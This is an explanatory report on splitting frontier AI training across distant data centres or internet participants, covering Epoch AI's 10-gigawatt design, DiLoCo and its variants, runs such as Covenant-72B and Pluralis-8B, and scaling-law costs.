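In 2025 Epoch AI worked out what a 10-gigawatt training run would need if no single site could power it. The design uses 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The plant with the most spare capacity, at Rock Springs in Maryland, runs only when local demand peaks and generates 2% of the electricity it could produce in a year. A data centre would stand near each plant, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the data centres. Epoch AI doubts that these plants would be available, but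 uses them to show roughly how much power a company could find.

Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 racks of NVIDIA's earlier GB200 NVL72 system, containing 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of their peak speed, the GPUs would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times the largest training run at the time. Epoch AI imagines using this compute to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

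The sites use data parallelism between them, and the methods that need faster links stay inside each site. The question is whether the sites can pool their gradients quickly enough:

1. Epoch AI puts the largest useful batch for this run at 1.1 billion tokens, so the model needs about 1.8 million updates.
2. To finish in 100 days, the sites have 4.8 seconds for each update.
3. If pooling may add at most 5% to the length of the run, it has to take less than about a quarter of a second.
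4. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre, which is one trip around the ring.
5. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). Links of 6 petabits per second carry that in 0.19 seconds.

Pooling therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, and the run lasts at most five days longer than it would on one campus. The delay could be shorter, because a site can start sending part of its gradient while it computes the rest.

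Distance turns out to matter much less than bandwidth. The 6-petabit links would each have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

Like the estimates of the data-movement limit, the design depends on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the largest useful batch grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, used at most 63 million tokens per step. With batches of that size, the 10-gigawatt run would need 32 million updates, one every 0.27 seconds, and pooling could make the run almost 80% longer.

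In another respect the design is pessimistic, because it assumes that the whole run consists of learning from existing text. Developers also use a lot of computation to have models generate text, such as attempts at problems that a program then scores, and this work is much easier to divide among sites.

### What the fibre would cost

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre | 4,800 km at about $60,000 per km | $290 million |
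| Network switches | About 240 at each of 23 sites, at $21,600 each | $120 million |
| Buildings | 7.4 gigawatts at $12 million per megawatt | $89 billion |
| GPU racks | 51,000 at $3 million each | $153 billion |

Epoch AI puts the building cost at $90 billion, although 10 gigawatts at $12 million per megawatt would come to $120 billion. The figures differ because builders quote the price per megawatt of computing equipment, while the 10 gigawatts also cover cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumes that a site draws 1.35 times as much power as its equipment, which leaves 7.4 gigawatts for the equipment and gives a building cost of about $89 billion.

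The network costs $410 million, or less than 0.2% of the whole project. This figure is probably too low, because the list doesn't include transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. Each link would carry about 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, with a transceiver at each end of every channel, so the ring would need about 345,000 transceivers. If each cost $10,000 (an invented price), they would add about $3.5 billion. That is over eight times the cost of the rest of the network, but still less than 1.5% of the project.

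### DiLoCo: training apart and merging later

A company that can't get such fast links can have its sites communicate less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for "distributed low-communication" training, describes a way to do this that was developed at Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps without contacting the others, and then the sites combine the changes to their copies.

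Suppose there are *M* sites, and all start a round with the same parameters, *θ*. A round has four stages:

1. Each site trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the data. Site *m* ends up with its own parameters, *θ*ₘ.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which gives Δₘ = *θ* − *θ*ₘ.
3. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ *M*.
4. They treat Δ as if it were a gradient and use it to update *θ*. Every site then starts the next round from the new *θ*.

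The simplest update is *θ* − Δ, which is just the average of the sites' parameters. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead, which carries over part of the earlier rounds:

*v* ← 0.9*v* + Δ

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*(Δ + 0.9*v*)

Here *v* is a running total that starts at zero, and *η* sets the size of the step. In the toy model, the single parameter *w* starts at 2 and should end at 3. In the first round one site moves *w* to 2.6 and another moves it to 2.8, so the differences are −0.6 and −0.8 and their average is −0.7. Plain averaging would give 2.7. With *η* at 0.6, momentum gives 2 + 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.63), or about 2.8. If the next round moves *w* in the same direction, the step will be larger, because *v* still contains most of the first round's average difference.

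Δ isn't really a gradient, because it combines hundreds of steps from each site, and each step began from a different point. The main reason to treat it as one is that it works. In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and merged every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Ordinary training with the same computation, in which the workers pooled gradients at every step, reached 15.30 and sent 500 times as much data. All these models had first trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way, and the largest in the study had only 400 million parameters.

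In the 10-gigawatt design, merging every 500 steps would mean one exchange every 40 minutes. If each exchange could take two minutes, again 5% of the time, links of about 10 terabits per second would be enough, instead of 6,000. But nobody has shown that DiLoCo works on a model of that size.

### Streaming DiLoCo

The original method reduces total traffic but not the peak. The sites send nothing for hundreds of steps, then all send every parameter at once and wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes to the method.

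First, they divided the model into fragments, each made of several layers, and merged the fragments at different times. With two fragments and *H* = 100, the sites merge one at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. Second, the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged version arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own version, which has changed in the meantime. Third, the sites send each number in the differences with only 4 bits, although they still do the arithmetic with 32 bits.

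In the team's simulation of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed links of only 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second, respectively. Streaming DiLoCo doesn't need much more bandwidth for larger models because their steps take longer, which leaves more time to send each fragment. The team also trained real models of up to 4 billion parameters, using two copies of each, and got about the same quality as with ordinary training.

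### Decoupled DiLoCo

In both versions the sites still advance in step, so a site that breaks down delays the others at the next merge. In April 2026 Google published a version that avoids this delay (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace without waiting for the others. A separate program, the syncer, keeps the shared copy of the model on ordinary processors.

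When a fragment is due for merging, the syncer collects it from the learners that are ready. It needs only one, but waits briefly for others if that won't delay any learner. It merges the copies, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text since their last merge, and sends the result to every learner. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the model from a healthy one and resumes training from there.

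To see how much time this would save, the team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. The table gives "goodput", the share of the cluster's time that goes to useful training steps. An "elastic" group can drop the chips around a failure and continue with the rest, but it must stop for tens of seconds to reorganise.

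| Simulated chips | One group, not elastic | One elastic group | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

At 2.4 million chips, 16 learners would therefore do more than twice as much useful work as one elastic group. But the team chose the simulation's failure rate arbitrarily, and it is high. Meta's Llama 3.1 run had about one interruption for every 5.6 years of GPU time. At that rate, 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as 425,000 do in the simulation. One elastic group would then have a goodput of roughly 75%, so splitting the chips among 16 learners would help much less.

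The experiments on real models tested whether models trained this way are as good as those trained in the ordinary way. The team used about a thousandth as many chips as in the simulation and imposed the simulated failures on them. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained by eight learners with the failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.6% on image tests. A model trained by an elastic group with the same failures averaged 69.7% and 59.4%. Models with up to 9 billion parameters also matched ordinary training when there were no failures. However, Douillard, Rush and colleagues mention that another group, Acker and colleagues, got worse models from its own version of DiLoCo than from ordinary training.

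One of the real experiments did cover long distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind post (Douillard, 2026), reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than ordinary synchronised training over the same distance. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because the ordinary method ran without the extra bandwidth a company would reserve for a large run. The more useful result is that Decoupled DiLoCo ran about as fast across the regions as inside one data centre.

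The method can also use spare chips. Google has mixed two generations of TPU in one run. The team also tested adding learners for part of a run, to simulate using chips that sit idle at other sites at night. Raising the number of learners from 4 to 16 for half of the computation cut the run's time by 38%. Ordinary data parallelism with the same extra chips cut it by 20%.

### The price of more copies

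DiLoCo saves bandwidth, but the model usually gets worse as the number of copies grows. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* by training models of many sizes, merging the copies every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher the loss (the error in predicting unseen text) was than with ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text.

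| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

These small percentages matter because loss falls slowly as computation increases. In these experiments, doubling the computation reduced loss by only about 3%. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) converts the results into computation and finds that going from one copy to eight is like training with about a third less computation.

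The penalty was smaller for larger models. According to the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model lost about a quarter of the computation compared with a single DiLoCo copy. They lost about a fifth compared with ordinary training, because DiLoCo with one copy is slightly better than ordinary training. The penalty might nearly disappear for a frontier model if the trend continued, but with four copies it didn't shrink between 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger than either.

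In later experiments, Google found no clear penalty with eight learners, possibly because Decoupled DiLoCo merges the copies better. But it compared test scores, which vary by about a point by chance and could easily hide a 1% difference in loss.

This makes DiLoCo a poor way to save money on the network if a company can lay its own fibre. In the 10-gigawatt design, a quarter of the computation is worth about $60 billion, while the links that let the sites pool gradients at every step cost $410 million, or perhaps $4 billion with transceivers. DiLoCo makes more sense with only two copies, where there was almost no penalty, or when a company wants to protect against failures or use chips that it can't connect well.

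### What companies have done

Google has trained models across several data centres since its first Gemini, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, but the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear. For Gemini 2.5, Google used data parallelism across several buildings close together. Epoch AI guesses that there were two to four, perhaps all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. If they were all on one campus, the run did not let Google draw power from different regions.

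The best published measurement over a long distance comes from NVIDIA, which trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training on around 1,500 GPUs at each site ran at more than 96% of the speed of 3,072 GPUs in one data centre. That supports Epoch AI's conclusion that distance alone is not a serious obstacle. But NVIDIA sells the equipment, and the test used less than a thousandth as many GPUs as the 10-gigawatt design.

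Microsoft has built on a much larger scale. In November 2025 it announced a data centre near Atlanta, called Fairwater, and said it was connected to the first Fairwater site in Wisconsin and to older AI supercomputers (*Infinite scale*). A dedicated network joins the two Fairwater sites, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. TechInformed reports that Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year. Microsoft's Alistair Speirs says that instead of a single site training a model, "it's a network of sites supporting that one job" (*From Wisconsin to Atlanta*). His statement describes what Microsoft designed the network to do and, unlike NVIDIA's figure, doesn't show how much speed a training run loses between the sites.

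The Atlanta site is already large by itself. Epoch AI, which had satellite images up to May 2026, estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw 636 megawatts and has the computing power of 769,000 H100s, a 2022 GPU used as a common unit. NVIDIA also sells equipment for linking such sites. Its *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric*, updated in August 2026, promotes Spectrum-XGS network equipment to developers whose training no longer fits in one data centre.

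### Why companies still prefer one campus

Splitting a training run across sites adds work even when the network is fast enough. Each long link adds a possible point of failure. Engineers have to schedule work across sites of different sizes and keep the sites consistent when saving copies of the model's state. The company needs permits from several states for the buildings and the fibre between them, and skilled builders in each place.

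A company with a single campus can also choose from more training methods, because any method that works between distant sites works on one campus too, but the reverse isn't true. If researchers found a better method that needed constant communication, the owner of 23 scattered sites might not be able to use it. Splitting each layer across distant sites is already impractical. The 120-layer model in Epoch AI's latency calculation needs 480 exchanges per step, which would take at least 2.4 seconds over 1,000 kilometres, however much bandwidth the links had.

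Epoch AI therefore expects companies to get as much power as they can in one place and to spread out only when they have to. Companies' plans so far fit this expectation. Crusoe, a data-centre builder, has designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming that could grow to 10 gigawatts, the same size as OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio. Neither campus has reached that size, so it is still unknown whether one place can supply that much power. For projects above 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects networks of sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

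### Many sites, one owner

Training a model across distant sites spreads out the computers but leaves one company in control of them. In Epoch AI's design, one company would own all 23 sites, choose the training data and keep the finished model. Decoupled DiLoCo lets learners work more independently than earlier methods did, but Google still decides what they train, and its syncer holds the shared copy of the model.

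The same is true of Microsoft's network. It serves OpenAI, Microsoft's Superintelligence team and its Copilot assistant, so sites hundreds of miles apart work for a handful of developers. Microsoft owns the chips in Atlanta, and Epoch AI puts the cost of that site at $24 billion. Even the smaller sites in the 10-gigawatt design would cost about $10 billion each on average, including racks, so a small owner could not afford any of them even if a frontier run were split into 23 parts.

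## Can many small owners train a frontier model over the internet?

A company that splits a training run between its own sites can lay fibre to connect them. People who pool their hardware over the internet have to use the connections they already have, and a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculated how long such connections would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, by ordinary data parallelism:

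1. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. In batches of 63 million, that makes about 235,000 updates.
2. For each update, every participant sends a gradient and receives the combined one. At 32 bits per parameter, that is 2 × 671 billion × 32, or about 43 trillion bits.
3. At 60 megabits per second, 43 trillion bits take about 8 days.
4. At 8 days each, 235,000 updates take about 5,000 years.

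Faster chips wouldn't help, because all of that time is spent on communication. Each participant would also need almost 11 terabytes of memory to hold a copy of the model during training, at the usual 16 bytes per parameter.

### Sending less

With DiLoCo, participants exchange data less often because each trains alone for many steps before they merge their changes. Merging once every 500 steps cuts the 5,000 years to about ten. But the model gets worse as the number of copies grows, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a central run to get the same result.

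A newer method, SparseLoCo, also makes each exchange much smaller by sending only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how the company Covenant AI used it to train a model with 72 billion parameters. In each round, participant *m* starts from the shared parameters *θ*, trains alone for 30 steps and ends up with *θ*ₘ. The round then has four more stages:

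1. The participant computes its change, Δₘ = *θ* − *θ*ₘ, and adds most of what it held back in earlier rounds: *c*ₘ = 0.95*e*ₘ + Δₘ.
2. It picks out the largest numbers in *c*ₘ, rounds them to 2 bits each and sends the result, *s*ₘ.
3. It stores the remainder for the next round: *e*ₘ ← *c*ₘ − *s*ₘ.
4. Every participant downloads the others' updates and applies the average: *θ* ← *θ* − *α* × average of *s*ₘ. Covenant AI kept *α* at 1 until late in the run, then lowered it to 0.65.

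Suppose a model has four parameters, a participant may send only one number per round, and nothing is rounded. The participant's changes in the first round are 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so it sends 0.5 and stores the other three. In the second round its changes are 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.3. Adding 95% of each stored number gives 0.1, −0.29, 0.095 and 0.585, and it sends 0.585. That number includes 95% of the fourth parameter's first-round change, sent one round late.

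In the real run, participants divided the numbers into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 from each block. Each number took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the full block at 32 bits per number would have taken 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Participants also merged only every 30 steps, which brought the total reduction in traffic to about 4,400-fold. If these methods worked equally well for DeepSeek-V3, the 5,000 years would become a little over one.

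### Splitting the layers between owners

SparseLoCo still requires every participant to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research, a company that works on training over the internet, instead uses pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds only a few layers and passes results to whoever holds the next few. A gaming GPU can then help train a model far too big for its memory.

The results passed between layers are large. Pluralis's 2026 model represents each token with 5,120 numbers, and each piece of text has 4,096 tokens. At 32 bits per number, that makes 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. The participants repeat this transfer at every boundary between owners, in both directions, for every piece of text.

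Pluralis avoids this by designing the layers so that everything they add lies in a small "subspace" known to all participants. Locating a point in a room normally takes three coordinates, but two are enough if the point is on a tabletop and everyone knows where the table is. In the same way, about 51 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct all 5,120 exactly, and sending them takes about 0.03 seconds.

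Slow links hold back larger models less when owners split them this way. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that the data crossing a boundary grows in proportion to the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), while the arithmetic in each layer grows with the square of the width. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic, so each unit of computing needs half the bandwidth. Delays also matter less, because a fixed round trip is a smaller share of a longer computation. Some of the gain disappears if the wider layers no longer fit on participants' GPUs, because the chain then needs more owners and more trips between them.

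### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the easiest kind of training to spread over the internet. A model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the work is generating attempts, which machines can do independently. Each machine needs a copy of the model, but the copy can be several updates old.

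Another company, Prime Intellect, used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. More than 800 participating machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much computation as the machines that updated the weights. But the run improved QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that someone else had already trained. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central installation.

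Adapting an existing model can be easier in other ways too. In *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026) made adaptation more than 40 times faster over 200-megabit connections, partly by dropping 95% of the numbers passed between layers. They corrected the resulting errors with an occasional complete pass. Their analysis predicts no benefit for training from scratch, because the weights change too quickly for old corrections to stay useful.

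### The runs so far

The table lists the main attempts to train a model from scratch over the internet. The FLOP figures are estimates based on 6 FLOP per parameter per token, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured the total.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Node-0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs in total |
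| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants at a time, with at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (May–June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 contributors' machines at a time and 44 of Pluralis's |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s |

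INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 8-bit numbers and 100 steps between merges. Its GPUs trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then waited 8 minutes for the merge. Only participants that Prime Intellect approved could join, so the project did not have to deal with strangers.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI let anyone with the right hardware join, and paid participants in the currency of Bittensor, a blockchain network. Some people might send worthless updates just to collect the money. To prevent this, a program called Gauntlet scores the updates. In each round, a validator applies some of them to the model, one at a time, and measures how much each reduces the loss on a small sample of text. The validator also runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date.

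Gauntlet detects copying by giving participants different text to train on. A genuine update should help most with the participant's own text, so an update that helps more with other text gets a negative score. The program keeps a ranking from round to round, which reduces the effect of luck. It selects at most 20 updates for each merge and scales them by their typical size so one huge update can't dominate. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round, and 16.9 of these counted.

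Training the model took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹²). Lidin and colleagues compared it with two models trained in ordinary data centres, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
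| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

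Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, with less computation than either. It also scored far above INTELLECT-1, which got 32.7 on MMLU, where guessing gets 25. So internet training can produce a competent model of this size. The comparison doesn't show how much internet training reduces quality, because the models learned from different data, and developers have become better at choosing data since Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

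Each participant needed at least eight B200 data-centre GPUs. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting them costs about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day, and objects that "almost no one can join" on those terms.

The connections were probably better than a home's, too. Lidin and colleagues report that merging took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, with each node limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. An update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes even after compression. At those speeds, uploading one update would take over two minutes and downloading 19 would take ten. Both times are longer than the reported 70 seconds, so the limits may have applied to each GPU separately. Downloads grow with the number of participants, which makes this design hard to extend from 20 to thousands.

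### Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B

Pluralis came much closer to using home computers. According to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Pluralis had already trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model, Node-0, with 303 active participants, many on connections slower than 100 megabits per second. For Pluralis-8B in 2026, it raised the minimum connection speed to 200 megabits per second and required a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Over half the contributed machines had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming GPUs.

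Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40 days, but the run continued throughout. It processed 63% as many tokens per unit of listed computing power as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. Its loss was only slightly higher than that of a single-cluster reference run, which stopped after less than half as many steps. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but it can't show whether compression raised the loss.

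The run also depended heavily on Pluralis. The company's machines held all of the first and last layers, which took 30% of the pooled computing power. It also ran 20 machines in the middle of the chain, and if these were as fast as its others, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total. Pluralis decided who could join. It had machines at every stage of this run and stored the saved copies of the model, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds the full weights in their system.

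Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, has the most parameters of these models but by far the least training. It processed 1.1 billion tokens in about two days before Macrocosmos stopped it to save money. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 2 trillion tokens, which would take about seven years at its speed of 9,000 per second. All 48 GPUs were rented and were in five American data centres. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, and it shows that 16 separate machines can share a 100-billion-parameter model over the internet at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place.

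Cruz also argues that Orion is cheaper to join, since one A100 costs $1.25 an hour and the 16 that hold a copy of the model cost $20. But eight B200s cost only 2.5 times as much as those 16 A100s and have about 3.6 times their listed 16-bit speed, so each calculation costs more with Orion's design.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest frontier runs. But the computation used in the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs was growing 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years (Epoch AI estimates five and a half).

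Whether the trend can continue depends on how much hardware people will contribute, and Epoch AI looked at three comparisons:

- **Folding@home**, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A network that sustained this for 100 days could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the frontier models of 2023.
- **Bitcoin** miners have equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, enough for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
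- **Idle AI chips** could in theory provide even more. The world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre had less than 2% of them.

None of these closely matches AI training. Folding@home's peak was brief, and *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) puts it at half Epoch AI's figure. Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them, but mining machines can't train AI models, so their owners would have to buy new hardware. The stock of AI chips includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which those companies have little reason to lend to a rival project. Epoch AI thinks pooled projects could reach only a fraction of the idle chips. It concluded that internet training had room to grow for another three to six years but would not catch up this decade.

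The runs of 2026 fall well short of the trend. Growth of 20 times a year from Consilience's 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP would have led to a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest in the table, used less than a tenth of that. It used about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, so if frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between frontier runs and the largest run over the internet has roughly tripled, from about 1,000 times to about 3,000. One year is a short test, since a single large run could restore the trend.

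Members of the Bittensor network announced a trillion-parameter training run for May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). They had restarted the project from its public code after Covenant AI left the network in April and its founder called Bittensor's decentralisation "theatre". It is unclear whether the run took place.

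### Bandwidth or hardware?

Long, who works at Pluralis, argues that a pooled network could eventually have far more computing power than any company. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts. Long accepts that pooled training might cost more, but the extra cost would be worth paying if larger runs produce better models and most users choose the best model. Pooling also saves some money, for example by using computers that people already own and cheap power in places too small for a data centre.

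The comparison with Bitcoin has weakened since 2024. OpenAI's planned Ohio campus alone is linked to at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. Comparing electricity use also overstates how much AI hardware the same miners could buy. The miners' $30 billion of equipment comes to less than $2 billion per gigawatt, while the racks and buildings in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design cost about $24 billion per gigawatt.

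Epoch AI agrees with Long that slow connections are not the main obstacle. It estimates that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model eight times as large, with about 64 times the computation, and that overlapping communication with training could allow four times as much computation again. The total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the same connections. Nobody has combined all these methods at that size, and some may not work together. The participants would also have needed about 256 times as much computing power, unless they trained for much longer.

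Pluralis-8B gives an idea of how many home computers a frontier run would need. In that run, about 105 machines did 3.1 × 10²² FLOP in 40 days. At the same rate per machine, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, would need roughly 700,000 machines for 100 days. Applications to join Pluralis-8B came from only 612 internet addresses.

Even so, Pluralis had more applicants than it could use. It admitted at most 60 contributors at a time, and 404 of the 612 applicants never got in. If more machines had held the same layers, their copies would have been more likely to diverge, so a model of this size could use only a limited number. A larger model has more layers to share out and could use more contributors. For now the method limits how many contributors a small run can use, but the supply of hardware would limit a frontier run.

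An open-model project can also ask for a donated cluster. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026, using computing donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori (*Open Athena's Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched (2026)*). Marin plans to use about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 11 NVL72 racks, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is more than five times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, and a single donor is providing all 792 GPUs.

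## Does AI development still reward size?

Under Grosch's law, a computer that cost twice as much did four times the work. By contrast, an AI developer that spends ten times as much on a training run gets a model that predicts text only slightly better. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic triple or quadruple their spending on computing every year. They can justify this if a slightly better model is worth much more to customers and enough customers share the cost of training it.

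### What ten times the computation buys

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the size of the run. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, most of them small, and fitted this formula:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵅ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵝ

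*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer who wants more parameters has to train on fewer tokens.

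The first published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for its own model, Chinchilla. The corrected constants, which agree with the ratio of 20, are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658.

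The table applies them to Chinchilla and then to runs with 10 and 100 times the computation, with the increase split equally between parameters and data.

| FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.921 |
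| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase in computation lowers the total loss by 2.7%. That is about a third of the loss that training can reduce, and the next tenfold increase removes a third of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the computation. If output is measured by reducible loss, AI training has steep diseconomies of scale.

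A larger training run can also use more text instead of a larger model. Chinchilla took the same computation as Gopher, an earlier model, but had a quarter of the parameters and learned from about four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on the MMLU exams, against Gopher's 60%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later re-tested and confirmed the Chinchilla paper's advice to increase parameters and data together.

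Developers now often train models that are smaller than this advice suggests, because a smaller model costs less to run. If Chinchilla had half the parameters and twice the tokens, the formula would give a loss of 1.979 instead of 1.974. That increase is equivalent to wasting about a sixth of the training computation, but every answer would cost half as much. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, or about 860 for each of the 35 billion parameters it uses per token.

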